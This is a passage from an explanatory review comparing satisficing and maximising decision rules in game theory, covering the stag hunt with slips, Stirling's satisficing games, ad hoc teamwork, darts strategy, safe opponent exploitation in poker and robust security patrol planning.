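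Most games need much less tolerance. Pradelski and Tarbush proved that nearly all games with many players have an equilibrium where one player plays a best or second-best reply and everyone else plays a best reply. The share of exceptions shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows. Only about 63% of games have a Nash equilibrium without randomisation. These figures count every possible set of preferences equally, and the games that people and firms play may not be typical.

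Some games with more structure are certain to have an equilibrium. Suppose firms choose between production methods and all prefer the one whose inputs are least in demand. This game has a Nash equilibrium in which no firm randomises. If each firm also slightly prefers to use the same method as a particular rival, that equilibrium can disappear, but an equilibrium that allows second-best replies still exists.

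Players can also find these equilibria by trial and error. Suppose each player occasionally reconsiders its action and picks at random from its k best replies to what the others are doing, with k at least 2. In nearly all games with many players and a limited number of actions, play eventually reaches a satisficing equilibrium and stays there. Players have to see each other's actions to follow this procedure. Execution noise is easier to include because players can rank their intended actions by expected payoff. This gives another game of the same kind.

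### Searching until everyone is satisfied

Satisficing can also lead players to a Nash equilibrium, if they count only a best reply as good enough. In *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021) study what they call satisficing paths, which are sequences of strategies in which any player already giving a best reply, or within a small tolerance of one, keeps the same strategy. The others may change to any strategy, including a worse one.

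The freedom to make a poor choice is useful in matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If the players take turns giving best replies without randomising, they cycle through the same outcomes and never settle. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose heads at random, with probability one half.

Suppose that both players start by always showing heads. The matcher is winning, so it stays put. The other player switches to showing heads with probability 0.4 and tails with probability 0.6. Its best reply would be to always show tails, so it remains free to change again. Heads is no longer the matcher's best reply either, because tails is now more likely to match. Both players can therefore switch to showing heads half the time, which brings them to the equilibrium in two steps.

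Yongacoglu and colleagues proved that a satisficing path to equilibrium exists from any starting point in every two-player game, and in every game where the players' positions are interchangeable, however many players there are. These results also cover stochastic games, where the players' actions affect the situation they face next.

The equilibrium needn't be good for the players. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation always yields a payoff at least 1 lower than defection. With a tolerance below 1, a cooperator is never satisfied, so the search can end only at or near mutual defection. Aspiration learners can settle on cooperation because they compare their payoffs with their past payoffs rather than with the most they could get from one change of action.

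The existence of a path doesn't mean that players will find it, so Yongacoglu and colleagues also designed a learning algorithm for games with interchangeable players. The players see the current situation and their own payoffs, but not the others' actions. They keep their strategies fixed for a while to measure how well they do. Satisfied players then keep their strategies, and the others search a finite set of alternatives, sometimes at random. This leads to an approximate equilibrium with high probability, but the guarantee applies only if every player uses the algorithm.

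## Which rule works better with unfamiliar teammates?

An agent working with an unfamiliar teammate doesn't know which rule the teammate follows or how often the teammate's actions go wrong. This can cause problems even when both want the same result.

The standard example is the stag hunt. Two hunters choose at the same time between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Each hunter does better by hunting stag if the other does, so the only obstacle to the best result is doubt about what the other will do.

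### The stag hunt with slips

Suppose that each hunter's action flips with probability ε = 0.1, and that the agent thinks its partner intends stag with probability p. The partner then actually hunts stag with probability

r = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

Hunting stag is worth 4r on average, where r is the chance that the partner actually hunts stag, and hunting hare is worth 3. A maximiser therefore intends stag if r is above 0.75. At ε = 0.1, this requires p, the chance that the partner intends stag, to be above 0.8125, compared with 0.75 without slips. In general, p must be above (0.75 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which rises to 0.92 at ε = 0.2 and to 1 at ε = 0.25. If slips are more common than that, the maximiser intends hare even when it is certain that its partner intends stag. Noise can therefore change which action is better in this game, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it only shrank the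 advantage of one action.

The choice made by a satisficer using the target-probability rule barely depends on p. If its target is 3, it intends hare, because hare always meets the target and stag does so only when the partner hunts stag too. If its target is 4, it intends stag even if it thinks its partner is unlikely to hunt stag, because only a joint stag hunt meets the target.

Both targets can lead to poor choices. With p = 0.5, the satisficer with a target of 4 intends stag, for an expected payoff of 2.1, although intending hare would give it 2.9. With p = 1, the satisficer with a target of 3 intends hare, for an expected payoff of 3.06, although intending stag would give it 3.54.

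### Who sets the target?

Since the target decides the matter, it is important who chooses it and whether the teammates choose the same one. These are the expected payoffs for two satisficers when ε = 0.1:

| Targets | First hunter | Second hunter |
|---|---|---|
| Both 4 | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| Both 3 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| First 4, second 3 | 0.66 | 3.06 |

A designer who builds both hunters can give each a target of 4, but a designer who builds only one has to guess the other's target. A hunter with a high target does worst of all when its partner has a low one. More generally, Stirling and Moon (2001) point out in *A Praxeology for Rational Negotiation* that what satisfies one agent may depend on what satisfies the other. The agent could adjust its target to the payoffs it gets, as in aspiration learning, but that takes many rounds with the same partner.

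Two maximisers can fail in the same way if one trusts its partner and the other doesn't. But a maximiser that sees its partner hunt hare several times will lower p and switch to hare, while a satisficer with a fixed target of 4 will keep hunting stag alone.

### Is a looser standard easier to share?

One argument for satisficing in teams is that teammates should find it easier to agree on one of many good-enough plans than on a single best plan. Suppose two people have to pick a meeting place without talking, and get nothing unless they pick the same one. The first values meeting at A, B and C at 10, 9.8 and 9.6. The second has the opposite ranking. If each goes to their favourite, they never meet. If each picks at random from the places they value above 9, they meet a third of the time.

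But a one-in-three chance of meeting is not very good, and it would be no higher if both satisficers ranked A first, whereas two people who went to their favourites would then always meet. To meet reliably, satisficers who accept the same three places also need a convention, a signal or a shared way of breaking ties.

Always going to one's favourite place ignores how likely the other person is to go there, so it isn't expected-utility maximisation either. If the first person thinks the other is 34% likely to choose B and 33% likely to choose each other place, B is worth 3.33 and her favourite, A, only 3.30, so a difference of one percentage point is enough to make her give up A.

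The other argument is that satisficers leave slack, which absorbs a partner's mistakes. Suppose a tight plan is worth 10 if the partner makes no mistake and 0 if it does, while a loose plan is worth 8 either way. A satisficer with a target of 8 always prefers the loose plan. A maximiser prefers it only if the partner makes mistakes more than 20% of the time, because below that rate the tight plan has the higher expected value.

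The satisficer therefore does better with a partner that is clumsier than it seems. If the maximiser expects slips 10% of the time and the true rate is 30%, it chooses the tight plan and averages 7, while the satisficer averages 8. If the rate really is 10%, the satisficer averages 1 less than the maximiser. A satisficer with a target of 10 would choose the tight plan with any partner, so the protection comes from the modest target rather than from satisficing itself.

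### Stirling's satisficing games

The engineer Wynn Stirling has tried to define "good enough" for teams without using an aspiration level. Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002), in *Satisficing Equilibria*, give every option two scores, one for how well it achieves the goal and one for what it costs. Each set of scores adds up to 1 across the options. An option is good enough if

effectiveness ≥ b × cost,

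where b is normally 1. Lowering b relaxes the standard, and at least one option always passes if b is no higher than 1.

The test compares an option's benefits with its own costs rather than with a fixed target. In an example from *Socially Rational Models for Autonomous Agents* (Archibald, Stirling and Nokleby, 2008), a buyer rates five cars for performance, reliability and affordability. Two of the cars have the same total rating. One is cheap and passes, with an effectiveness of 0.133 and a cost of 0.067. The other performs better but fails, because its effectiveness of 0.267 is lower than its cost of 0.333.

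In a team, each joint plan has scores for the group. A player's scores for its own action are the sums over everything the others might do. Stirling and colleagues illustrate this with two players who have two actions each, here called up and down for the first player and left and right for the second:

| Joint plan | Effectiveness | Cost | Effectiveness ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, left | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
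| Up, right | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.33 |
| Down, left | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| Down, right | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With b = 1, the group accepts "up, right" and "down, left". The first player accepts only up, which has an effectiveness of 0.68 and a cost of 0.60. The second accepts only left, which has an effectiveness of 0.58 and a cost of 0.50. Together they would play "up, left", which the group rejects. If everyone lowers b to 0.933, the group also accepts "up, left", and they have an agreement.

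Stirling and colleagues treat the reduction in b as a measure of how much the players had to compromise. They also prove that any action a player finds acceptable is part of at least one plan the group accepts at the same b, so no player is excluded from the negotiation at the start. The compromise may still be poor. In the example, "up, left" has a lower ratio than either plan the group accepted at first.

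The scores can also depend on what another player wants. Archibald and colleagues imagine one person choosing a car's model and another choosing its colour. Suppose the first scores a convertible at 0.9 if the second is set on red, and at 0.2 if the second is set on green. If the second scores red at 0.6 and green at 0.4, the convertible's overall score is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.62. This lets a player defer to a partner who has a strong preference without always giving in.

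### Could a richer utility function do the same?

In the stag hunt, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a maximiser's utility can include its partner's payoff. A maximiser that values both hunters' payoffs equally intends stag whenever p is above 0.34, because it also counts the partner's loss from hunting alone. This makes it far more cooperative without satisficing.

Stirling and Moon call such redefinitions a device to trick individual rationality into unselfish behaviour. Archibald and colleagues, following the economist Amartya Sen, object that any behaviour can count as maximising if interests are defined freely. They also argue that ordinary utility functions can't represent an agent that makes a sacrifice only if its partner wants it to, because those functions depend on what others do, not on what others prefer.

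The complaint about freely defined interests is fair, but Stirling's scores can be chosen just as freely. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, whether the players cooperate depends on two numbers that describe how willing they are to take risks for each other and to go their separate ways. The argument about conditional sacrifice is weaker, because game theorists have long studied games in which a player's utility depends on the other players' private characteristics, which can include their preferences.

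Stirling and colleagues also show that their set of good-enough options is the solution to a maximisation problem. If a set's value is the sum of (effectiveness − b × cost) over the options in it, the set with the highest value contains exactly the options that pass the test. The theory offers a convenient way to describe social preferences and to keep several options open while a team negotiates, but it doesn't show that a teammate who maximises a suitable utility function would do worse.

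Archibald and colleagues tested the approach in a simulation where agents had to visit all 100 points of a random network while staying in radio contact. If no plan was acceptable to everyone, the agents gradually lowered their standards. A lone agent travelled 46.3 units on average over ten networks. Each agent travelled 21.5 units in a team of three, and 17.3 in a team of five with a shorter radio range. Some agents stopped exploring to relay messages between the others, although no rule specified this.

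Several plans were often acceptable, so the agents used a fixed series of tie-breaks, starting with the plan that reached the most new points. This worked because the agents were all identical. An unfamiliar teammate might break ties differently, and then the agents would face the same problem as the two people choosing a meeting place. The simulation did not include a team of maximisers for comparison.

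### Teams with threshold goals

Rajasekaran, Bansal and Vardi (2023), in *Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Satisficing Goals*, study players who move among a finite set of situations and collect rewards forever, with later rewards counting for less. Each player cares only about whether its total reward meets its threshold.

A small game shows how maximising can destroy an outcome that is good for both players. In one version with numbers, rewards halve in value every round. The first player can take 10 immediately, which leaves the second with nothing, or hand over control. The second player then gets 1 per round for as long as it keeps control. When it gives up control, the first player gets 640 and the game is effectively over.

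A second player that maximises never lets go, because one more round always adds a little to its total. The first player foresees this and takes the 10. If the second player instead wants a total of at least 0.9, it can let go after four rounds, when it has 0.94. The first player's 640 is then worth 20, so both players do better than when the second player maximises.

The threshold has to be right, since a second player who wanted a total of 1 would keep control forever. Even a threshold of 0.9 makes the good outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. Once the second player has 0.9, it doesn't care whether it lets go or stays, so a first player who expects it to stay will still take the 10. A maximiser who could bind itself in advance would promise to let go after four rounds, because 0.94 is better than nothing. Maximising ruins the outcome here because the player can't make binding promises.

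The main theorems are about the computation needed to decide whether a game has a Nash equilibrium in which a particular group of players meet their thresholds and the rest do not. Rajasekaran and colleagues prove that a computer can decide this using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the game, although it may take a very long time. The same holds if each player has several thresholds and tries to meet as many as possible.

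Giving a satisficer several thresholds makes it behave more like a maximiser. If the thresholds cover the whole range of possible rewards and neighbouring thresholds are never more than d apart, then in any equilibrium of the threshold game, no player could raise its actual reward by d or more by changing only its own strategy. It is an open question whether every such near-equilibrium also corresponds to an equilibrium of some threshold game.

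Thresholds have another practical advantage. According to *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (2021), an earlier study of two-player games, designers can combine them with requirements about the order of events, which isn't possible in general when the player must get the highest possible reward.

The theorems require each round of delay to divide a reward by a whole number, so the reward loses at least half its value every round. That is a very steep discount for most teams. The model also leaves out execution errors. An equilibrium describes strategies that are already matched to each other, but two strangers could both know that a good equilibrium exists and still choose strategies from different equilibria.

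### Experiments with unfamiliar partners

Computer scientists study this problem as ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) defines ad hoc teamwork as cooperating with unfamiliar agents without prior coordination or any control over them. Zero-shot coordination is very similar but assumes that all teammates have the same reward. Most work on ad hoc teamwork makes that assumption too, according to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026).

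The recent experiments described here compare agents that maximise reward, or reward adjusted for risk. They show what helps a maximiser cope with a stranger, but none of them tests a satisficing agent. The closest test of satisficing with strangers is the earlier experiment in which S# played with people, but S# is partly a maximiser.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the stag hunt with slips. Agents moved around a 9 × 9 grid, and the reward was 4 each for hunting stag together, 2 for hunting hare and 0 for hunting stag alone. Some agents were risk-averse and others were not. After training, the researchers varied the probability that a fixed action, such as always moving in the same direction, would replace the partner's chosen one. They ran 200 tests at each probability.

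The most risk-averse agents settled on hunting hare and earned a team return of about 20, while the least risk-averse hunted stag and earned about 60. Gonzales and colleagues report each agent's return under noise as a share of its return without noise. By that measure, noise hardly affected the hare hunters but sharply reduced the stag hunters' return. A stag hunter would have to lose two-thirds of its return to fall to the hare hunter's level, so the hare hunters' larger share doesn't prove that they earned more.

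The evidence for caution is better in Overcooked, a video game in which two players share a small kitchen and prepare and deliver soup. Moderately risk-averse agents did about as well as the others when nothing went wrong. When the fixed action replaced 30% of the partner's moves, the moderately risk-averse agents kept 60% to 80% of their return, while agents that ignored risk kept less than 40%.

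An expected-utility maximiser can also be this cautious. In a single decision, a common measure of risk ranks actions as if a payoff of x had a utility of 1 − e^(−kx), where a higher k means more aversion to risk. With k = 1, payoffs of 3 and 4 have utilities of 0.950 and 0.982. In the stag hunt that opened this section, the agent would then intend stag only if its partner was at least 97% likely to hunt stag. With ε = 0.1, even a partner that intends stag hunts it only 90% of the time. The agent therefore always intends hare, as would a satisficer with a target of 3.

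Other researchers prepare agents for weak teammates by including weak partners in training. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses 16 Overcooked partners of varying style and skill, including copies saved partway through training, and tests the agent with 16 different partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that practice with varied, imperfect partners also helped agents work with people, though scores were generally lower with people than with other programs.

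An agent can also work out its partner's strategy during play. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a study with 119 participants, an agent that did this achieved significantly higher team scores than both agents it was compared with. *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) explains that predicting a teammate's next action helped in its own experiments because an agent without predictions may do a job that its teammate is already doing.

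Flexibility can be a disadvantage when a task demands precise roles. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested two agents designed for a wide range of partners, including uncooperative ones. In one kitchen layout where each player had to stick to a role, both did worse than an agent trained simply to give the best response to a population of partners. The researchers suggest that preparing for uncooperative teammates made the two agents less effective there. The loose plan has the same drawback when the partner is reliable.

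All these methods depend on which partners the designer expects. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) points out that researchers often pay little attention to the probabilities they assign to different partners. In the stag hunt, raising p from 0.80 to 0.82 changes a maximiser's choice.

An agent can also misread a partner by assuming that the partner always chooses the best plan. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) consider a household robot whose human partner leaves it to carry a bulky object. The person may be unable to lift the object or may just prefer to do something else, and the robot should plan differently in each case.

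Tisnikar and colleagues' program simulates how the team would behave with partners of different abilities and favours the abilities that best match what happened. The first version compared the partner's behaviour with a single plan for each set of abilities, and the second with a variety of plans, including imperfect ones. On 225 recordings of 15 people playing Overcooked, the second version estimated abilities substantially better. These estimates were made after the games were over, so the study doesn't show how much the improvement would have raised team scores. It does give a maximiser a reason to allow for teammates who satisfice, since an observer can mistake a good-enough choice for a lack of ability, as in darts.

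## Which rule works better against opponents?

The two stag hunters wanted the same result, but in a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so an opponent who can predict the agent's choice will use that prediction against it. The agent has to allow for its own execution errors, the opponent's errors, and the chance that an apparent weakness is a trap.

### When only winning counts

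Suppose a player trails by 25 points with one throw left. A safe throw always scores 20, while a risky one scores 35 half the time and 0 otherwise. The safe throw has the higher average score, 20 versus 17.5, but only the risky throw can win, and it does so half the time. If the player trailed by only 15, the safe throw would guarantee a win.

If a win has a utility of 1 and a loss 0, expected utility is the chance of winning. A maximiser who is 25 points behind therefore takes the risky throw, and so does a satisficer who follows the target-probability rule with a target just above 25. A player who maximises average score goes wrong, because the contest doesn't reward average score.

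The two rules agree only if the satisficer's target is the winning score. A satisficer who always aims for 20 points takes the safe throw and loses. The winning score is hard to know when the opponent still has turns left, so the player has to predict what the opponent is likely to do.

Haugh and Wang (2022), in *Play Like the Pros?*, did this for professional darts. Both players start on 501 and take turns throwing three darts, subtracting what they score. To win a leg, a player must be first to reach exactly zero, and the last dart must hit a double (the narrow outer ring or the central bullseye). A player who overshoots loses the whole turn's score.

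Haugh and Wang estimated the accuracy of the world's top 16 players in 2019 and calculated two strategies for each. The first minimises the expected number of turns needed to finish and ignores the opponent's score. The second is the player's part of a Nash equilibrium in which both players maximise their chance of winning. They found it by calculating one player's best reply to the other's strategy, then the other's best reply to that, and repeating until the results stopped changing.

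Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy, ignoring the opponent's score reduced a player's chance of winning a leg by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. The opponent's score matters mainly when someone is close to finishing the leg. The difference grows over a match and reached 2.3 percentage points in the best of 35 legs. For two evenly matched players, raising one player's chance of winning each leg by 0.4 percentage points raises their chance of winning a match of that length by about 1.9 percentage points.

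In one of Haugh and Wang's examples, Anderson needs 50 and has one dart left in his turn. If his opponent, Aspinall, also needs 50, Anderson should aim at the bullseye, which gives him a 46.8% chance of winning the leg. Any cautious target lowers that chance by 15% to 20%, because Aspinall will probably finish on his next turn. If Aspinall needs 150, Anderson should aim at the single 10 instead, which would leave him 40 and an easier finish on double 20. Under the strategy that ignores Aspinall, Anderson aims at the bullseye in both cases, which lowers his chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points in the second.

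### Opponents who slip

An opponent's mistakes can also separate strategies that look equally good against perfect play. In this zero-sum game, the numbers are the agent's payoffs:

| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays up | 0 | 2 |
| Agent plays down | 0 | 0 |

"Up, left" and "down, left" are both Nash equilibria, since neither player can gain by changing only its own action. But a player has no reason to play down, because if the opponent slips and plays right with probability ε, up earns 2ε on average and down earns nothing.

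Reinhard Selten turned this idea into a test in 1975. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if, for some pattern of slips that gives every action a positive probability, each player's strategy remains a best reply however small the slips become. "Up, left" passes this test, but "down, left" does not.

Maximin ranks up and down equally because each guarantees 0, and a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0 accepts either. A maximiser chooses up if it allows for any chance of a slip, so here maximising gains from errors without lowering the guaranteed payoff.

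Selten's test gives less help when slips are common. Both equilibria of the stag hunt pass it, yet once slips are more frequent than 25%, a maximiser should intend hare whatever its partner intends. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014) also object, in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, that this line of research mostly concerns the limit as errors vanish, while the police patrols they studied had a substantial chance of interruption.

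Quantal response, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey developed into an equilibrium theory in 1995, allows for frequent mistakes but makes costly ones rarer. In its most common form, the opponent chooses action b with probability

P(b) = e^(λU(b)) / Σ_b′ e^(λU(b′)),

where U(b) is the opponent's expected payoff from b. The formula has the same shape as the one for choosing darts targets, and a higher λ again means fewer costly mistakes.

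Suppose the opponent in the table expects the agent to play up. Left is then worth 0 to the opponent and right −2. With λ = 1, the opponent plays right 12% of the time, and with λ = 2 only 1.8%. If it expects the agent to play down, the two actions are worth the same, and it plays each half the time. The error rate therefore depends on the stakes, unlike the fixed ε of execution noise.

In a quantal response equilibrium, both players choose in this way and each correctly predicts the other's probabilities. With λ = 1 for both, the agent plays up about 61% of the time and the opponent plays right about 23% of the time. An agent that makes no mistakes should instead always play up against this opponent.

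The agent needs data to estimate λ, and Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe (2014), in *Stop the Compartmentalization*, point out that counter-terrorism agencies often have too little. They describe a more cautious method that assumes only that an attacker is at least as likely to choose a better target as a worse one. The defender then prepares for the most damaging behaviour that fits this assumption.

### Safety or profit?

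In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the agent at least a fixed average payoff, called the value of the game, against any opponent. As *Student of Games* (2021) explains, the strategy can do better if the opponent makes mistakes. But it may earn much less than a strategy designed to exploit those mistakes.

In rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time, which averages 0 against any opponent. Suppose the agent suspects that its opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper would then earn an average of 0.25 per round. But if the agent is wrong and the opponent switches to scissors, the agent loses 1 every round.

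Restricted Nash response is a compromise between the two. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, imagine a modified game in which the opponent must follow the agent's model of it with probability p, and may otherwise play as it likes. The agent uses its part of a Nash equilibrium of this modified game. In the example, the results are:

| Weight p on the model | Agent's strategy | Average payoff if the model is right | Worst average payoff |
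|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.167 | −0.333 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The middle strategy earns two-thirds of the highest possible gain at a third of the risk. A cruder compromise, playing paper with probability one third and the equilibrium strategy otherwise, has the same worst case but gains only 0.083. The middle strategy does better because it drops scissors, the worst move against the suspected opponent, and keeps some rock to protect against an opponent who plays scissors.

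Johanson and colleagues proved that every restricted Nash response has this efficiency. For each one, there is a limit on worst-case loss within which no other strategy does better against the model. An earlier method searched for such strategies directly, but it needed too much computation for all but very small games, and researchers had used it only in rock-paper-scissors.

### Exploiting poker programs

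Johanson and colleagues tested their method in two-player limit Texas Hold'em, where players bet in fixed amounts. They built two strategies against each of seven poker programs, an approximate best response to a model of that program and a restricted Nash response. They chose p for the second so that a perfect opponent could win only about 100 units per hand from it in a simplified version of the game. A unit is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 units per hand.

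The table shows winnings per hand for four of the programs. "Others" means the average against the other six programs and a near-equilibrium player.

| Program exploited | Best response: against it | Best response: others | Restricted response: against it | Restricted response: others | Near-equilibrium player: against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 | 41 |
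| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 | 36 |
| S1399 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 | 68 |

The best responses won the most from the programs they targeted but lost heavily to the rest. The restricted responses won less from their targets but still came out slightly ahead against the other programs. The near-equilibrium player averaged between 51 and 59 against those same programs, so a restricted response prepared for the wrong program still won less than the near-equilibrium player did.

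An agent can reduce that sacrifice by learning which opponent it faces. In another test, a program chose among four restricted responses during matches of 1,000 hands. It won more than the near-equilibrium player against two competition programs that had not been used to build these responses. A similar program that chose among four best responses did poorly.

The poker results are strong evidence against treating a model of the opponent as certain. A maximiser can avoid doing so by giving some probability to the model being wrong, as it can with beliefs about its own errors.

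### What later work adds

Choosing p is harder when the agent has to learn about the opponent while playing. The program in Li and Huang (2026), *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, starts with equilibrium play and counts the opponent's actions in similar situations. It treats a frequency as a weakness only when the statistical evidence clearly shows that it differs from the equilibrium frequency. It then assumes the smallest deviation that fits the evidence and calculates a restricted response.

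Before using a new strategy, the program calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against it per hand on average, and rejects the strategy if that amount exceeds a set limit. A mistaken model can then reduce the program's profit, but it can't push the expected loss per hand above the limit. The program can still lose far more on a single unlucky hand.

Li and Huang tested the method against 24 scripted opponents in Leduc hold'em, a very small version of poker. It gained 6.2 times as much as a method that waited for much stronger evidence before exploiting any opponent, and all its strategies stayed within the budget. Mixing equilibrium play with a best response to the same model, as in the coin toss above, exceeded the budget by a factor of 13.6. The check requires a search of the entire game, so its exact guarantee applies only to games small enough to search completely.

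According to *Safe Equilibrium* (2022), an agent can also adjust its risk budget from round to round and still be safe over the whole match. For example, it can risk only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes. This helps in the up-and-down game, where the agent gains something each time the opponent slips to the right. It doesn't help in rock-paper-scissors, because playing each move equally often earns 0 against every mistake and leaves the agent with no gains to risk. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves that, in repeated zero-sum games, an agent can exploit poor strategies with essentially no expected risk.

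These guarantees don't make the opponent model accurate. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) showed that existing methods may never learn an opponent's true strategy, even if the opponent never changes it and the game goes on forever. The paper's algorithm does learn it if the agent's observations are informative enough.

In large games, the exact equilibrium may be unknown. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, therefore measure safety against the worst-case payoff of the approximate strategy the agent already has. This standard is lower than the value of the game, but the agent can meet it.

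With more than two players, or when the players' interests partly coincide, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees the agent its equilibrium payoff. Damer and Gini propose a method for two-player games in which interests partly coincide. The agent sets a safety margin and states its confidence in its prediction of the opponent.

### Is a guaranteed minimum a kind of satisficing?

*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) states the safety requirement in a form that resembles the threshold rule. If the agent has a trusted strategy that guarantees an average of v, and is willing to risk b of it, it may use any strategy x for which

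W(x) ≥ v − b,

where W(x) is the expected payoff of x against the opponent that is worst for it. Even the moves that the agent makes only to learn about its opponent have to meet this condition.

The floor v − b works like an aspiration level, but the agent then maximises rather than satisfices, looking within the set for the strategy that earns the most against the suspected opponent. A pure satisficer could stop at any strategy in the set. In rock-paper-scissors with b = 1/3, it could play rock two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third, which loses 0.083 per round to the opponent who favours rock.

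The same behaviour can also come from maximising expected utility. Suppose the agent gives probability p to its model, and the rest to an opponent who knows the agent's strategy and plays the best reply to it. Its expected payoff from a strategy is then

p × (payoff against the model) + (1 − p) × W(x),

and a restricted Nash response maximises this. Guaranteed-minimum methods are thus best described as maximising under a satisficing constraint, and in many cases a maximiser with suitable beliefs would choose the same strategy.

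The two rules differ in what the agent has to know. A poker player may find it easier to say how much it can afford to lose per hand than to estimate the probability that its opponent is secretly a perfect player. But someone still has to choose that limit, as with robust satisficing. The limit also applies to the average loss, so it doesn't meet Simon's stricter requirement that every possible outcome be acceptable.

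### Patrols with execution errors

Security patrols bring the agent's own slips back into the problem. In a typical model, a defender chooses how often to protect each target, and an attacker watches the patrols before deciding where to strike. Yin, Jain and colleagues, in *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty* (2011), give an example with two targets and one patrol unit:

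| | Defender's payoff if protected | Defender's payoff if unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Target A | 10 | 0 |
| Target B | 0 | −10 |

The attacker gains 1 by attacking an unprotected target and loses 1 by attacking a protected one, so it prefers whichever target seems less protected. The standard plan protects each target half the time and assumes that the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour by choosing A, which gives the defender an expected payoff of 5. But if B looks even slightly less protected than A, the attacker chooses B and the defender's expected payoff is −5.

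Yin and colleagues' method, RECON, allows for limited errors in how often the defender protects each target and in what the attacker sees. It chooses the plan with the highest worst-case payoff under these errors. If the defender makes no errors but the attacker's estimates can be off by 0.1, RECON protects A just under 40% of the time and B just over 60%. The attacker still chooses A, and the defender's expected payoff is 4.

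A maximiser who knew about the errors would choose nearly the same plan as RECON. If each of the attacker's two estimates is equally likely to be off by any amount up to 0.1, protecting A about 41% of the time gives the highest expected payoff. This plan averages 4.06, compared with 4 for RECON's plan. The standard plan averages 0 because it ignores the errors.

In larger games with 80 targets, the standard plan was worth 2.9 on average without errors. Errors of at most 0.01 could reduce this to −7.0, and errors of at most 0.1 could reduce it to −8.0. With the larger errors, RECON guaranteed −0.7 and ordinary maximin guaranteed −4.1. RECON was bound to come first because it maximises the same worst case that the researchers measured, but the standard plan's fall is still large.

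### What robustness costs

With two targets, RECON's protection costs 1 if there are no errors, because the defender gets 4 instead of 5. Jain, Yin and colleagues, in *Addressing Execution and Observation Error in Security Games* (2011), provide a game with five targets that shows the same trade-off:

| Plan | Payoff with no errors | Worst payoff with errors of up to 0.05 of both kinds |
|---|---|---|
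| Standard | −0.31 | −3.87 |
| RECON, allowing for errors of up to 0.05 | −1.00 | −1.70 |

The robust plan leaves the first target unprotected, since a successful attack there means a loss of only 1 for the defender, and uses the patrols to keep the attacker away from targets where the loss would be larger. The defender's payoff is 0.69 lower when nothing goes wrong and 2.17 higher in the worst case.

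Jain and colleagues also ran simulations in which errors were random. The attacker watched a limited number of patrols and estimated from them how well the defender protected each target. With ten targets and 100 observations, a RECON plan that allowed for errors of 0.01 earned 0.56, while one that allowed for errors of 0.1 earned −0.73. The second plan gave up too much to guard against errors that rarely occurred.

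An older method, COBRA, earned −0.15 in the same simulation. It is designed for a kind of satisficer, an attacker who may accept any target nearly as good as the best one. Its results depend on a guess about how far below the best target the attacker will settle. In the five-target game, raising this margin from 2 units to 3 lowered the defender's expected payoff from −1.38 to −2.07.

The simulation shows that a defender who greatly overestimates the noise can lose more than one who makes a modest allowance for error. It didn't include the standard plan, so it can't show whether a small allowance beats none when errors are random.

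### When the schedule falls apart

RECON adjusts a plan in advance but doesn't specify what a patrol should do after something has gone wrong. That was the main problem for officers checking fares on the Los Angeles Metro. Interruptions such as writing a citation or making an arrest disrupted four of the five trials of schedules calculated in advance. An officer who missed a train often had to abandon the rest of the schedule, because it listed trains and stations that she could no longer reach in time.

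Delle Fave and colleagues replaced the fixed schedules with policies that specify what to do next from any station at any time. They compared three approaches in simulations of the Red Line, with six patrol units working for three hours and delays of ten minutes:

| After an interruption, officers | Fall in revenue as the chance of a delay rises from 0 to 25% | Fare evasion when the chance of a delay is 5% |
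|---|---|---|
| Go back to base | 75.4% | 74.3% |
| Choose their next action at random | 37.0% | 43.9% |
| Follow the new policy | 3.6% | Barely higher than with no delays |

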